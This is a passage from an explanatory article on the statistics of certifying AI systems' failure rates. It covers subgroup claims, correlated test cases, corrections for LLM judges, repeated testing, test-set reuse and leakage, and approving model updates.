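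But reweighting makes the result less precise, and Wiesbrock warns that the tester has to recalculate the significance level. After reweighting, the first tester's 1,000 photos give an estimate only as precise as one from 335 random photos, because it depends heavily on just 100 dogs. The second tester's photos are equivalent to about 465 random ones. Even 1,000 random photos with an accuracy of 90.7% wouldn't establish "at least 90%" with 95% confidence.

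As with importance sampling, weights cannot correct for a class that is missing from the test, such as dogs if the first tester had photographed none. They also correct only for recorded properties. If all the cat photos came from a well-lit studio, the result would still be wrong for cats in dark gardens.

Following the advice to make the model as fine as possible can also make a good system look very bad when each class gets few tests. If a class has had no failures in n tests, Wiesbrock and Großmann set its failure rate to 1/(n + 1) rather than zero. Suppose a tester divides a domain into 100 equally common classes, runs ten tests in each and sees no failures. The rule gives every class, and therefore the whole domain, a failure rate of 9.1%, whereas 1,000 random cases without a failure would support "at most 0.3%" with 95% confidence.

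Their formula for dividing new tests among the classes, which they call Neyman allocation, omits the square root in Neyman's rule. In the X-ray example, it would assign 81% of the tests to blurred images instead of 41%, making the estimate hardly more precise than one from a simple random sample.

### Claims for each subgroup

Even if the test cases include every group in the right proportion, a system can have a low average failure rate and still work badly for one group. Wiesbrock describes a train that is allowed to overlook a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it overlooks people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system meets the requirement even though it's 200 times as likely to overlook a person with dark skin.

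In their earlier paper, Wiesbrock and Großmann proposed handling such cases by giving all skin colours equal weight in the test. This isn't enough, since the two groups in the train example already have equal weight. In the later report, Wiesbrock asks for evidence that the system meets the limit in each group separately. The tester treats each group as its own domain and keeps all other properties in the proportions they have within that group.

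The smaller a group is, the higher its failure rate can be while the overall claim still holds. If the overall failure rate is at most 1%, the rate in a group that makes up 5% of all cases could still be as high as 20%. In a group that makes up 1% or less, the system could fail every time.

Making a separate claim about each group requires a sample from each group. With a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, a zero-failure plan needs 299 cases per group, or 5,980 for 20 groups. The tester has to seek out members of small groups, because collecting 299 cases from a group that makes up 1% of the population would otherwise take about 29,900 random draws. The total can be smaller if groups overlap, as one X-ray can count both for women and for patients over 80. It is much larger if every combination of properties needs its own claim, since five properties with four values each form 20 groups but 1,024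 combinations, which would need 306,176 cases.

A good system will almost certainly fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.1% in every group, it gets all 5,980 cases right with a probability of 0.999^5,980, or 0.25%. On average, about five of the 20 groups will have at least one failure, just by chance. The developer can avoid this with larger plans that allow some failures:

| Plan for each of 20 groups | Total tests | Chance that a system at 0.1% passes in all groups |
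|---|---|---|
| (299, 0) | 5,980 | 0.25% |
| (473, 1) | 9,460 | 18% |
| (628, 2) | 12,560 | 59% |
| (773, 3) | 15,460 | 85% |
| (913, 4) | 18,260 | 95% |

If the groups together cover the whole domain, the developer doesn't need an additional test for the overall claim. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so it can't exceed 1% unless at least one group's rate does.

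The parties should also choose the groups before the test. A tester who searches the results for the worst group will nearly always find one that looks bad, even if the system works equally well for everyone.

### Does the consumer's risk add up?

Schweighofer and colleagues treat the consumer's risk as also growing with the number of tests. They require a system to meet all its minimum requirements at a chosen "family-wise" significance level, which limits the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. One method they describe is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With 20 groups and an overall risk of 5%, each test is allowed a risk of 0.25%. A zero-failure plan would then need 597 cases per group, or 11,940 in total. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% in every group would pass about once in 150,000 attempts.

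The correction is unnecessary if the system has to pass every test, as Berger (1980) proves in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. Suppose the X-ray system fails 1% of the time for patients over 80. To be accepted, it has to pass the test for that group, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. The other 19 tests can only lower its chance of acceptance. The overall consumer's risk is therefore at most 5%, even if the results of the tests depend on one another. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test.

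The worst case for the consumer is a system that is at the limit in one group and nearly perfect in the others. Its chance of passing is close to 5%. A system at the limit in two groups would pass only 0.25% of the time if the two samples are independent.

Berger gives the example of upholstery fabric, for which an American standard set nine requirements, including strength, colourfastness and flammability. Describing how all nine measurements depend on one another would be very difficult, but a buyer can easily test each one separately and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. The same reasoning applies when a developer sets separate limits for missed pneumonia and false alarms.

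The producer's risk grows with each additional test, as it does for a product inspected for several characteristics, and the Bonferroni correction raises it further.

The correction is appropriate if the developer tests 20 groups and then advertises the system for whichever groups it passed in, because each group is a new opportunity for a false claim. If the system is exactly at the limit in all 20 groups and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 64%. The same problem arises if the developer keeps testing new versions until one passes. It doesn't arise if the certificate requires the system to pass in every group.

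### Does a general-purpose assistant have a domain?

An X-ray system receives images from a machine, whereas an assistant such as ChatGPT receives whatever its users type, from legal questions to requests for code. Nessler and colleagues therefore treat assistants as a special case, which can still be tested if the claim is limited to typical first prompts, the messages with which users begin a conversation. A tester can check whether the assistant answers typical questions correctly, or whether the pictures it produces meet a requirement on discrimination. Nessler and colleagues think this restricted use could serve as a basis for certification.

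They don't think the same approach works for the rest of the conversation. A user who is unhappy with the first answer rewrites the question or asks another, and so searches for a particular output. A random sample of prompts can't predict what a determined user will eventually find, whether or not the user means any harm. But a tester can measure how often the assistant produces unethical content that nobody asked for, because that doesn't depend on a user searching for it.

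Someone still has to define "typical". If a company drew first messages at random from a month of its records, people who use the assistant all day would count far more than occasional users. Drawing users first and then one message from each would give a different failure rate, as with the two hospitals. The company could also treat a whole conversation as one test case, but a user's second message depends on the assistant's first answer, so the tester can't replay old conversations with a new model. The test would need live users or a program that imitates them, and with a program the claim would be about imitated users.

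A broad domain also makes the overall failure rate less informative. If 0.5% of first prompts ask about medicine doses, an assistant could get every one of them wrong and still have an overall failure rate below 1%.

The population is much easier to define when the assistant has a specific job. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) uses Wald's sequential test to calculate an upper limit on the number of tokens needed to certify a system whose answers vary randomly. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The calculation applies to a specified application domain, which someone has to supply. Schweighofer and colleagues also cover systems with a specific intended use, and leave general models to future work. A hospital that uses an assistant only to summarise its discharge letters can define the domain much as it would for X-rays.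 The same assistant will have a different failure rate in a law firm, which would need its own test.

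## What if the test cases are correlated or the verdicts are wrong?

Suppose a system that detects pedestrians in video makes no mistakes on 3,000 test frames taken from 100 videos. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same street, light and people, so they are not independent cases. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 independent cases would support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, but this test may support only "at most 1.5%", or even 3%. Wrong verdicts are a separate problem, because the person or program that checks the outputs may make more mistakes than the system itself.

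### Cases that come in groups

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the results on two cases from the same group, here two frames from one video. If ρ is 0, the results are independent, and if it's 1, all the frames in a video pass or fail together. With ρ = 0.5 and an overall failure rate of 1%, a system that fails on one frame has about a 50% chance of failing on any other frame of the same video.

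Correlation makes the number of failures vary more from test to test. If v is the variance of the result on one frame, m independent frames have a total variance of mv. Correlated frames add ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the total becomes mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor by which the variance grows is the design effect, a standard tool of survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

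Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 30 frames per video and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 3,000 frames count as about 194 independent cases. For other values of ρ, the results are:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 1,224 | 0.24% |
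| 0.2 | 6.8 | 441 | 0.68% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

The design effect describes variance, so applying it to a test with no failures is an approximation. An example shows why the bound can be that high. Suppose low sun appears in 3% of videos, and the system misses pedestrians in half the frames of those videos and never fails in the others. Its failure rate is 1.5%, and ρ is about 0.5. A random set of 100 videos has a 4.8% chance (0.97^100) of including no videos with low sun, in which case the system passes on all 3,000 frames.

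A tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because identical results don't show whether failures would occur together or separately. The cautious option is to count groups instead of cases, which is equivalent to setting ρ to 1. This gives an upper bound of about 3% for 100 videos. The bound is valid for any ρ, because the system is at least as likely to fail somewhere in 30 frames of a video as on a single one of those frames. A claim of "at most 1%" would then need 299 videos.

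Extra frames from the same videos add little. With ρ = 0.5, ten frames from each of the 100 videos count as 182 independent cases, 30 frames as 194, and any number of frames as at most 200. Doubling the number of videos doubles the effective sample size.

Groups aren't always as obvious as videos. Klie and colleagues point out, for example, that labels can depend on the annotator who made them.

### How strong is the correlation in practice?

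Many tests of language models contain groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) for Anthropic's models on three such benchmarks, with and without an adjustment for groups. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions are about the same passage of text, and in MGSM each maths question appears in ten languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect, and from it the effective sample size:

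| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Adjusted error ÷ unadjusted error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

Qiu (2026) measured ρ in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates, ρ was about 0.74 for a small maths model. Ten variants of one template therefore gave about as much information as 1.3 independent problems. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, a 95% confidence interval calculated without accounting for the shared templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

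The correlation was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where ρ was about 0.04. Even so, a score from 40 tasks in two repositories was only as precise as one from about 26 tasks chosen at random.

Qiu recommends estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark or a pilot test with at least 15 groups. Widening the confidence intervals by the square root of the design effect then brought their coverage to 93–98%. Estimating the variation between groups from the test itself worked less well, giving 85% coverage with ten templates and none when every task came from a single repository.

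Borrowing a value of ρ is risky for a failure-rate claim, though. Qiu notes that ρ depends on the model and the benchmark, and the SWE-bench results came only from systems that solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks. The failures of a system that fails 1% of the time may be more concentrated, so counting groups is safer.

Standard software for error bars doesn't solve the problem. Miller's adjustment uses the differences between scores and their average, which are all zero after a test without failures, so the calculated error is also zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises the usual error bars for this reason. In its simulations, ordinary 95% intervals from 100 independent questions contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When the questions came in groups, Miller's adjusted intervals were also too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian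 model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage. But that model needs a prior for how similar the questions in a group are, and a test without failures does little to correct a bad prior.

### Many prompts or many answers?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester can collect 3,000 answers by giving it 3,000 prompts once each or ten prompts 300 times each. Using 3,000 prompts measures how often the model fails across the population of prompts, while repeating ten prompts measures how reliably it answers each of those ten.

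Suppose a tester collects 3,000 answers to ten random prompts. If the model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, the ten prompts will include none of the bad ones 90% of the time, and all 3,000 answers will then be acceptable. If the model instead has a 1% chance of failing each time it answers, whatever the prompt, the 3,000 answers are as informative as answers to 3,000 different prompts. The tester doesn't know beforehand which kind of model it is, but the zero-failure plan works for both when it uses one answer to each of 299 random prompts.

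Miller separates the two sources of chance in a formula. If x is the model's probability of success on a randomly chosen question, and the tester averages K answers to each of n questions, then

variance of the score = [variance of x + (average variance of a single answer) / K] / n

Repeating questions reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. The reduction cannot exceed two thirds, however many answers are collected.

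A test should run the model at the same temperature that users will have. Temperature is the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and Miller advises against lowering it to remove the randomness because that changes the model being tested. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between one third and one. It fails 33% of the time at its normal temperature but 25% at a temperature of zero.

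*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures how often AI agents break EU law, combines both kinds of repetition. It expands 60 original requests into 600 variants and runs each variant ten times. It then averages the ten runs and adjusts the standard errors for the 60 groups of variants. If an agent did nothing illegal in any of the 6,000 runs, counting every run as a separate test case would give an upper bound of 0.05% on its failure rate, while counting only the 60 original requests would give 4.9%. Even the higher figure would hold only if the 60 requests were a random sample from a stated population.

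### Missed failures and false alarms

All the calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. Suppose instead that a judge, which can be a person or a program, catches a share s of the failures and wrongly marks a share f of the good outputs as failures. If the true failure rate is p, the share of outputs marked as failures is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the judge misses one failure in five and raises no false alarms, a system with a 1% failure rate appears to fail only 0.8% of the time. The zero-failure plan then needs 373 tests instead of 299. If the judge misses half the failures, the plan needs 598.

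False alarms hurt the developer instead. If the judge marks 1% of good outputs as failures, a perfect system passes a 299-test zero-failure plan only 5% of the time. A plan that allows some failures can help, but it needs many more tests. With a limit of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.1%, perfect verdicts require 628 tests. If the judge has the same 1% false-alarm rate and misses one failure in five, it marks 1.79% of outputs as failures at the limit and 1.08% at the acceptable rate. Distinguishing those two rates takes about 3,000 tests, even if s and f are known exactly.

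It takes less work to have a person recheck every output that the judge marks as a failure. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the person rechecks only about three of 299 good outputs. If the person is always right, the only remaining problem is failures that the judge misses, and the tester can measure how often that happens by giving the judge known failures. A judge that catches less than 80% of failures has at most a 4.4% chance of catching all 14 in a set of 14. Requiring both this result and 373 test cases without a failure keeps the consumer's risk at or below 5%, for the same reason that Berger's fabric tests needed no correction. However, the 14 failures have to be typical of the system, and a good system produces few failures.

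### Correcting the failure rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for p gives a corrected estimate:

p̂ = (q̂ − f) / (s − f)

Here q̂ is the share of test outputs that the judge marks as failures. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' outputs. If a judge with s = 80% and f = 1% marks 2% of outputs as failures, the corrected failure rate is 1.27%. But if f is actually 1.5%, the corrected rate is 0.64%, so a small error in the false-alarm rate can change whether the system appears to meet a 1% limit.

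The tester usually has to estimate s and f by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones. If people have checked m_F failures and m_G good outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q̂(1 − q̂)/n + p̂² × s(1 − s)/m_F + (1 − p̂)² × f(1 − f)/m_G] / (s − f)²

When failures are rare, the last term in the square brackets matters most. With f = 1% and 100 checked good outputs, that term alone contributes a standard error of about 1.25 percentage points, which is more than the 1% limit. Reducing this to 0.2 points takes nearly 4,000 checked outputs, enough to test the system directly.

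Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and accepted 90% of right ones, using 1,000 test cases and 200 human-checked ones. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But the correction may be no better than using the human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they examined gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels, while one did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

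Their formula also shows why low failure rates are difficult for a judge. Even a judge that is right about 99% of good outputs and 99% of bad ones, and can check unlimited cases, beats human labels alone only when the true failure rate is between about 1% and 99%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. It converts a limit L on true failures into a limit of f + (s − f) × L on marked failures, where s is the share of true failures the judge marks and f is the share of good outputs it marks by mistake. It then subtracts a margin for chance in both the test and the estimates of s and f. Suppose L is 1% and a judge with s = 80% and f = 1% checks 10,000 outputs. The converted limit is 1.79%, but if s and f are estimated from only 100 failures and 100 good outputs, the margin lowers it to about 0.15%. A perfect system would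 then almost always fail the test, because the judge would mark about 1% of its outputs as failures.

The method is more useful for higher limits, such as the 25% in Feng and colleagues' main simulation. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare.

### Using the same correction for another system

Checking a judge once and reusing its error rates for every new system would save a lot of human work. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid even if the new system fails more or less often, as long as the judge identifies the new system's failures and good outputs as reliably as it did the original system's. That condition may not hold, because some failures are harder to notice than others.

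Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of a judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both scores with the same error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The difference s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

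Fiedler got the best results with PPI++, a method that starts from the human-checked score for each model and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on further cases. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 14 points, was still far off. A developer should therefore recheck the judge on outputs from every new version of a system before relying on a corrected failure rate.

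### How accurate are language models as judges?

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. Where the studies compared the judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. Li and colleagues also warn that a judge can share the weaknesses of the model it evaluates, and is then most likely to miss the failures that model makes.

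A single agreement figure doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It caught 97% of the wrong answers but also marked 15% of the good ones as wrong, often because they weren't specific enough. If the same judge graded a system with a true failure rate of 1%, it would mark about 16% of the answers as failures, and only one in 16 of those would be a real failure.

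The human checks are often small. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones, and agreed with two annotators on 48 of 50 randomly chosen findings. In both disagreements, the judge had rejected a correct match. The disagreement rate in this sample is only 4%, but the 95% upper bound on the judge's true rate is about 12%.

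How often judges agree with experts also depends on the question. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on 135 examples. The judges exactly matched the experts' combined verdict 92% of the time on whether a result was valid, but 67% of the time on a five-level score for its structure. The experts disagreed with one another to a similar extent.

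Human verdicts can be even less consistent. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. When verdicts disagree this often, a 1% failure rate has no clear meaning until someone defines failure more precisely.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 language models and three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the rules left room for interpretation, the examiners split between two reasonable readings, but nearly all the models sided with the majority of examiners. The models' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than 26 independent opinions, just as 30 frames of one video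 are weaker evidence than 30 separate videos.

A judge can also decline to give a verdict when its uncertainty is too high. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to set the cutoff so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a chosen limit. The tester can't leave out the undecided cases, because the system may fail most often on them. A person has to judge them, or the tester has to count them as failures.

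## What if the test is repeated until the system passes?

A system that fails on exactly 1% of cases passes the plan (628, 2) about once in 20 attempts. If its developer retests it on 628 new cases after every rejection, the chance of at least one pass is 40% within ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% within 20. A buyer who sees only the last result can't tell whether the system passed on its first attempt.

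Allowing ten attempts weakens the claim from "at most 1%" to "at most 1.46%", because a system with a failure rate of 1.46% has a 5% chance of passing at least one of the ten tests. But a developer can also have a good reason to try again, because a system with a failure rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, still fails this test 61% of the time.

### Rejected lots that come back

A lamp maker can sort a rejected lot, replace the dim lamps and resubmit it, so the second inspection is of a better lot. Some specifications for electronic parts allow one such resubmission and make a second rejection final. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (Revision E, 1989) counts only the first inspection of each lot towards the producer's record, so resubmitting a lot until it passes doesn't improve that record. After two rejections within five consecutive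 lots, the inspector switches to a stricter plan. After five rejections under the stricter plan, acceptance stops until the producer has taken corrective action.

A producer may also resubmit a lot without changing it. The US Defense Logistics Agency requires inspectors to use the original sampling plan for such a lot, so the retest can't be easier than the first test.

The drug industry calls retesting a product until it passes "testing into compliance". BioPharm International describes laboratories that retested a production lot until one sample met the specification, then accepted the lot on that result. The issue became prominent after a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and Barr Laboratories. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calling the practice "unscientific".

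FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) requires an investigation when a result fails. The laboratory first looks for a measurement error and can discard the result only if it finds clear evidence of one. Otherwise the manufacturer must also investigate production, and must keep a written record even if it rejects the batch. For an X-ray system, the equivalent would be checking whether the verdicts on the failed images were wrong. If they were right, the failures still count even if the system passes on a new sample.

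### What a further attempt costs

With a full record of attempts, a reader can combine the results. Suppose the same system fails six cases in each of nine tests and two in the tenth. It passes the tenth test, but across all ten it fails 56 of 6,280 cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.1% on its failure rate.

The parties can also plan for several attempts by dividing the consumer's risk among the attempts. If the first has a risk of 2.5% and the risk halves with each further attempt, the total never exceeds 5%. For a failure-rate limit of 1%, a zero-failure plan needs 368 cases for the first attempt, 437 for the second and 988 for the tenth. Each attempt takes only about 69 more cases than the one before, but all its cases have to be new. The developer may change the system between attempts.

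Schweighofer and colleagues describe two ways to control the risk across successive versions of a system. In fixed-sequence testing, every version is tested at the full 5% risk, but the series ends as soon as one fails. The fallback procedure gives each version a share of the risk, which carries over to the next version after a pass and is lost after a fail. With five versions and shares of 1%, the second version can be tested at a risk of 2% if the first one passed, which requires 390 clean cases. If the first one failed, the second is tested at 1% and needs 459.

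### Using the same cases again

New cases are expensive, so developers often reuse old ones. If they can see which cases failed, they can train the model on those, and even a bad system will then get all 628 right. The binomial formula no longer applies, because it assumes the system is as likely to fail on each test case as on cases in general.

Less obvious adjustments can have the same effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst who tries to predict coin flips from 10,000 random measurements. The analyst keeps the measurements whose correlation with the outcome has the same sign in the training data and in a test set of 10,000 cases, then combines the 500 strongest into a rule. The rule is right on over 63% of the test cases, although no rule can be right on more than 50% of new ones.

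Even a pass-or-fail result gives a developer some information about the test set. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model and tried 50 changes, all of which made it worse. After each change, the developer learned only whether the new model had passed a test on the same 100 cases. When each test had a 10% risk of passing a worse model and was not corrected for reuse of the cases, at least one worse model passed in 75% of the simulations. Corrected tests kept this share at 10%.

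The simplest correction counts the possible histories of results. After T tests there are at most 2^T sequences of passes and fails, and each sequence leads the developer to one particular next version. Dividing the risk by 2^T therefore covers every version that the developer might submit. For 32 tests on the same cases, a zero-failure plan with a limit of 1% needs

n ≥ ln(0.05 / 2^32) / ln(0.99), or 2,506 cases.

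*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes ease.ml/ci, a program that automatically tests new versions of a model. It includes a rule that needs fewer test cases, under which the tester replaces the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then every result has been a fail, so only one history is possible before each test, and dividing the risk by 32 is enough. The zero-failure plan then needs 643 cases, whereas 32 separate sets of that size would take 20,576. The developer can use the retired test set to build the next version.

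Fixed-sequence testing works on reused cases for a similar reason. The series ends at the first rejection, so if it is still running, every earlier result was a pass.

These calculations hold only if the developer learns nothing except the overall result. Dwork and colleagues also designed a method, Thresholdout, for developers who want to see scores. When the developer asks for a score, a program compares the model's results on the training and test sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the test set. If not, it returns the test score with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The required number of test cases is of the order of

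(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β) / τ)))

Here m is the number of questions, B the budget, τ the permitted error and β the risk of exceeding it. The number of questions has little effect, but the constants the formula omits are very large. For 100 questions, a budget of one, an error of one percentage point and a risk of 5%, the full theorem requires about 138 million cases. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use. In their coin-flip simulation, much looser settings prevented the false 63% result with 10,000 cases. But the reported accuracy could be off by four percentage points, which is far too much for a 1% limit.

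### Evidence from rebuilt test sets

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, apparently with less damage than the simulations suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photos that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They took the new photos from the same sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

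The better models lost less accuracy on the new photos. Each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. If the developers had fitted their models to the old photos, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of adjustment. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photos for ImageNet, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test set.

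This is good evidence that reuse did little harm to comparisons between models. A failure-rate claim would have been much less reliable. The best CIFAR-10 model failed on 1.6% of the old photos and 4.5% of the new ones, although the researchers had tried to reproduce the same population. The result is also weak evidence about what happens when a developer keeps adjusting one system until its failure rate falls below a fixed limit.

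### Test cases in the training data

A test set can be compromised before anyone uses it. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers had 112,120 images of 30,805 patients and randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to validation, so many patients had images in both sets. If a patient has four images and one of them is in the validation set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The model picked up features of individual patients and used them to predict the diagnosis. In later versions of the study, the developers kept each patient's images in the same set, and the model performed worse.

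An overlap between training and test patients makes the result too good, whereas correlation between test cases makes it less precise. Adding more images from the same patients doesn't correct this. The test in this example measured how well the model recognised pneumonia in patients it had already seen, while a hospital needs to know how it performs on new ones.

Schweighofer and colleagues list several other forms of leakage. A developer may use the whole data set, including the test cases, to choose which measurements the model receives, or train the model on data from after the date it is supposed to predict. A model for recognising bird calls might learn to tell audio formats apart if the recordings of each species came from a different source.

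Language models are especially prone to leakage because developers train them on huge amounts of web text, where published test questions can appear together with their answers. Suppose that half of the questions in a 628-question test were in the training data and the model gets all of those right. Only the other 314 questions then provide evidence of how it performs on new ones. A model that fails on 1% of new questions passes the plan (628, 2) 39% of the time instead of 5%. Searching the training data for exact copies can miss translated or reworded questions, so it's safer to write new questions after training ends.

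Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification. They accept that researchers need public benchmarks to compare training methods under identical conditions, but a certificate is about whether a particular system works in the real world. Once a fixed test set has commercial importance, nobody can rule out that information from it will reach the training process, either through the data or through what the engineers know when they design the model. A certifier should therefore keep the procedure for drawing cases fixed but draw new cases for each system.

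The argument is very strong for public test sets. It's weaker for a secret set whose owner reveals only passes and fails, since a larger sample can then compensate for limited reuse. But the owner also has to make sure the developer's training data doesn't include the same cases from another source.

### When the system changes

A test result applies only to the model with the exact settings that the tester used. If the developer retrains the X-ray system on new images, the earlier result doesn't apply to the retrained system. That system could even perform worse, because neural networks can lose abilities when they learn from new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

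Nessler and colleagues distinguish three types of system. A locked system doesn't change during use, and the developer has any new version assessed before release. For example, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports that the FDA required the maker of an image-based blood test to lock the whole procedure, from blood collection to the algorithm, before marketing. An updated system receives new versions too often for each to get a full test, and the updates are often automatic but supervised by humans. A self-optimising system changes itself during use, so nobody can test in advance what it will become. Nessler and colleagues designed their approach for locked systems but think it could be extended to a small number of controlled updates between full assessments.

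*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes a way to test every update to medical software on new cases. The developer locks each candidate version when proposing it. Its results on cases then collected during use determine whether it may replace the current version. This works if the correct answers for those cases become known soon enough.

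If an update is small, the tester can keep the old result and measure how often the new version's output differs from the old version's. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the share of cases on which their outputs differ. Suppose the old version had no failures in 736 random cases, which supports "at most 0.5%" with 97.5% confidence. If the two versions then give the same output on another 736 random cases, the tester can say with the same confidence that they differ on at most 0.5% of cases. Together, the two results support a claim of "at most 1%" for the new version with 95% confidence. Nobody has to judge whether the second set of outputs is correct, because the tester only compares them.

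Many updates change more than that. Renggli and colleagues therefore label only the cases on which the versions disagree, because the others can't affect the difference between their failure rates. They want to know accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence. In the table, the first two rows give the number of labelled cases that their basic method needs. The last row is for a more efficient method, which works because the measured change varies less by chance when two versions mostly agree:

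| What the tester measures | One version | 32 versions, results kept from the developer | 32 versions, developer told each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each version | 46,000 | 63,000 | 157,000 |
| Change from the previous version | – | 267,000 | 642,000 |
| Change, if versions differ on at most 10% of cases | – | 29,000 | 67,000 |

According to Renggli and colleagues, labelling only the disagreements reduces the labels needed to 2,188 per version if only one comparison is made. Their formula gives up to about 6,800 labels for each comparison if the developer learns the results of 32 comparisons on the same pool of cases. In a trial with eight successive versions of a program that recognises emotions in text, 5,509 test cases were enough to measure changes to within two percentage points, compared with 44,268 under the basic method.

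A margin of one percentage point is still as large as the limit in a 1% claim. Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline, known as "bio-creep". If each update is allowed to be 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, ten updates can raise the failure rate from 0.5% to 1.5% without any of them failing its test. Comparing every new version with the one that originally passed, or with the fixed limit, prevents this gradual decline from going unnoticed.

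## Does a passed test still hold after release?

Inspected lamps stay as good as they were when the batch was tested, but the X-rays a hospital takes next year may differ from the ones in the test. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that held-out test data predict future performance only if both come from the same unchanging process. In their audits, a common pitfall was the lack of controls for such changes. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds that nobody can fully describe how often each input will occur in a complex application such as automated driving. A measured failure rate therefore only approximates the rate in use.

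### Three kinds of change

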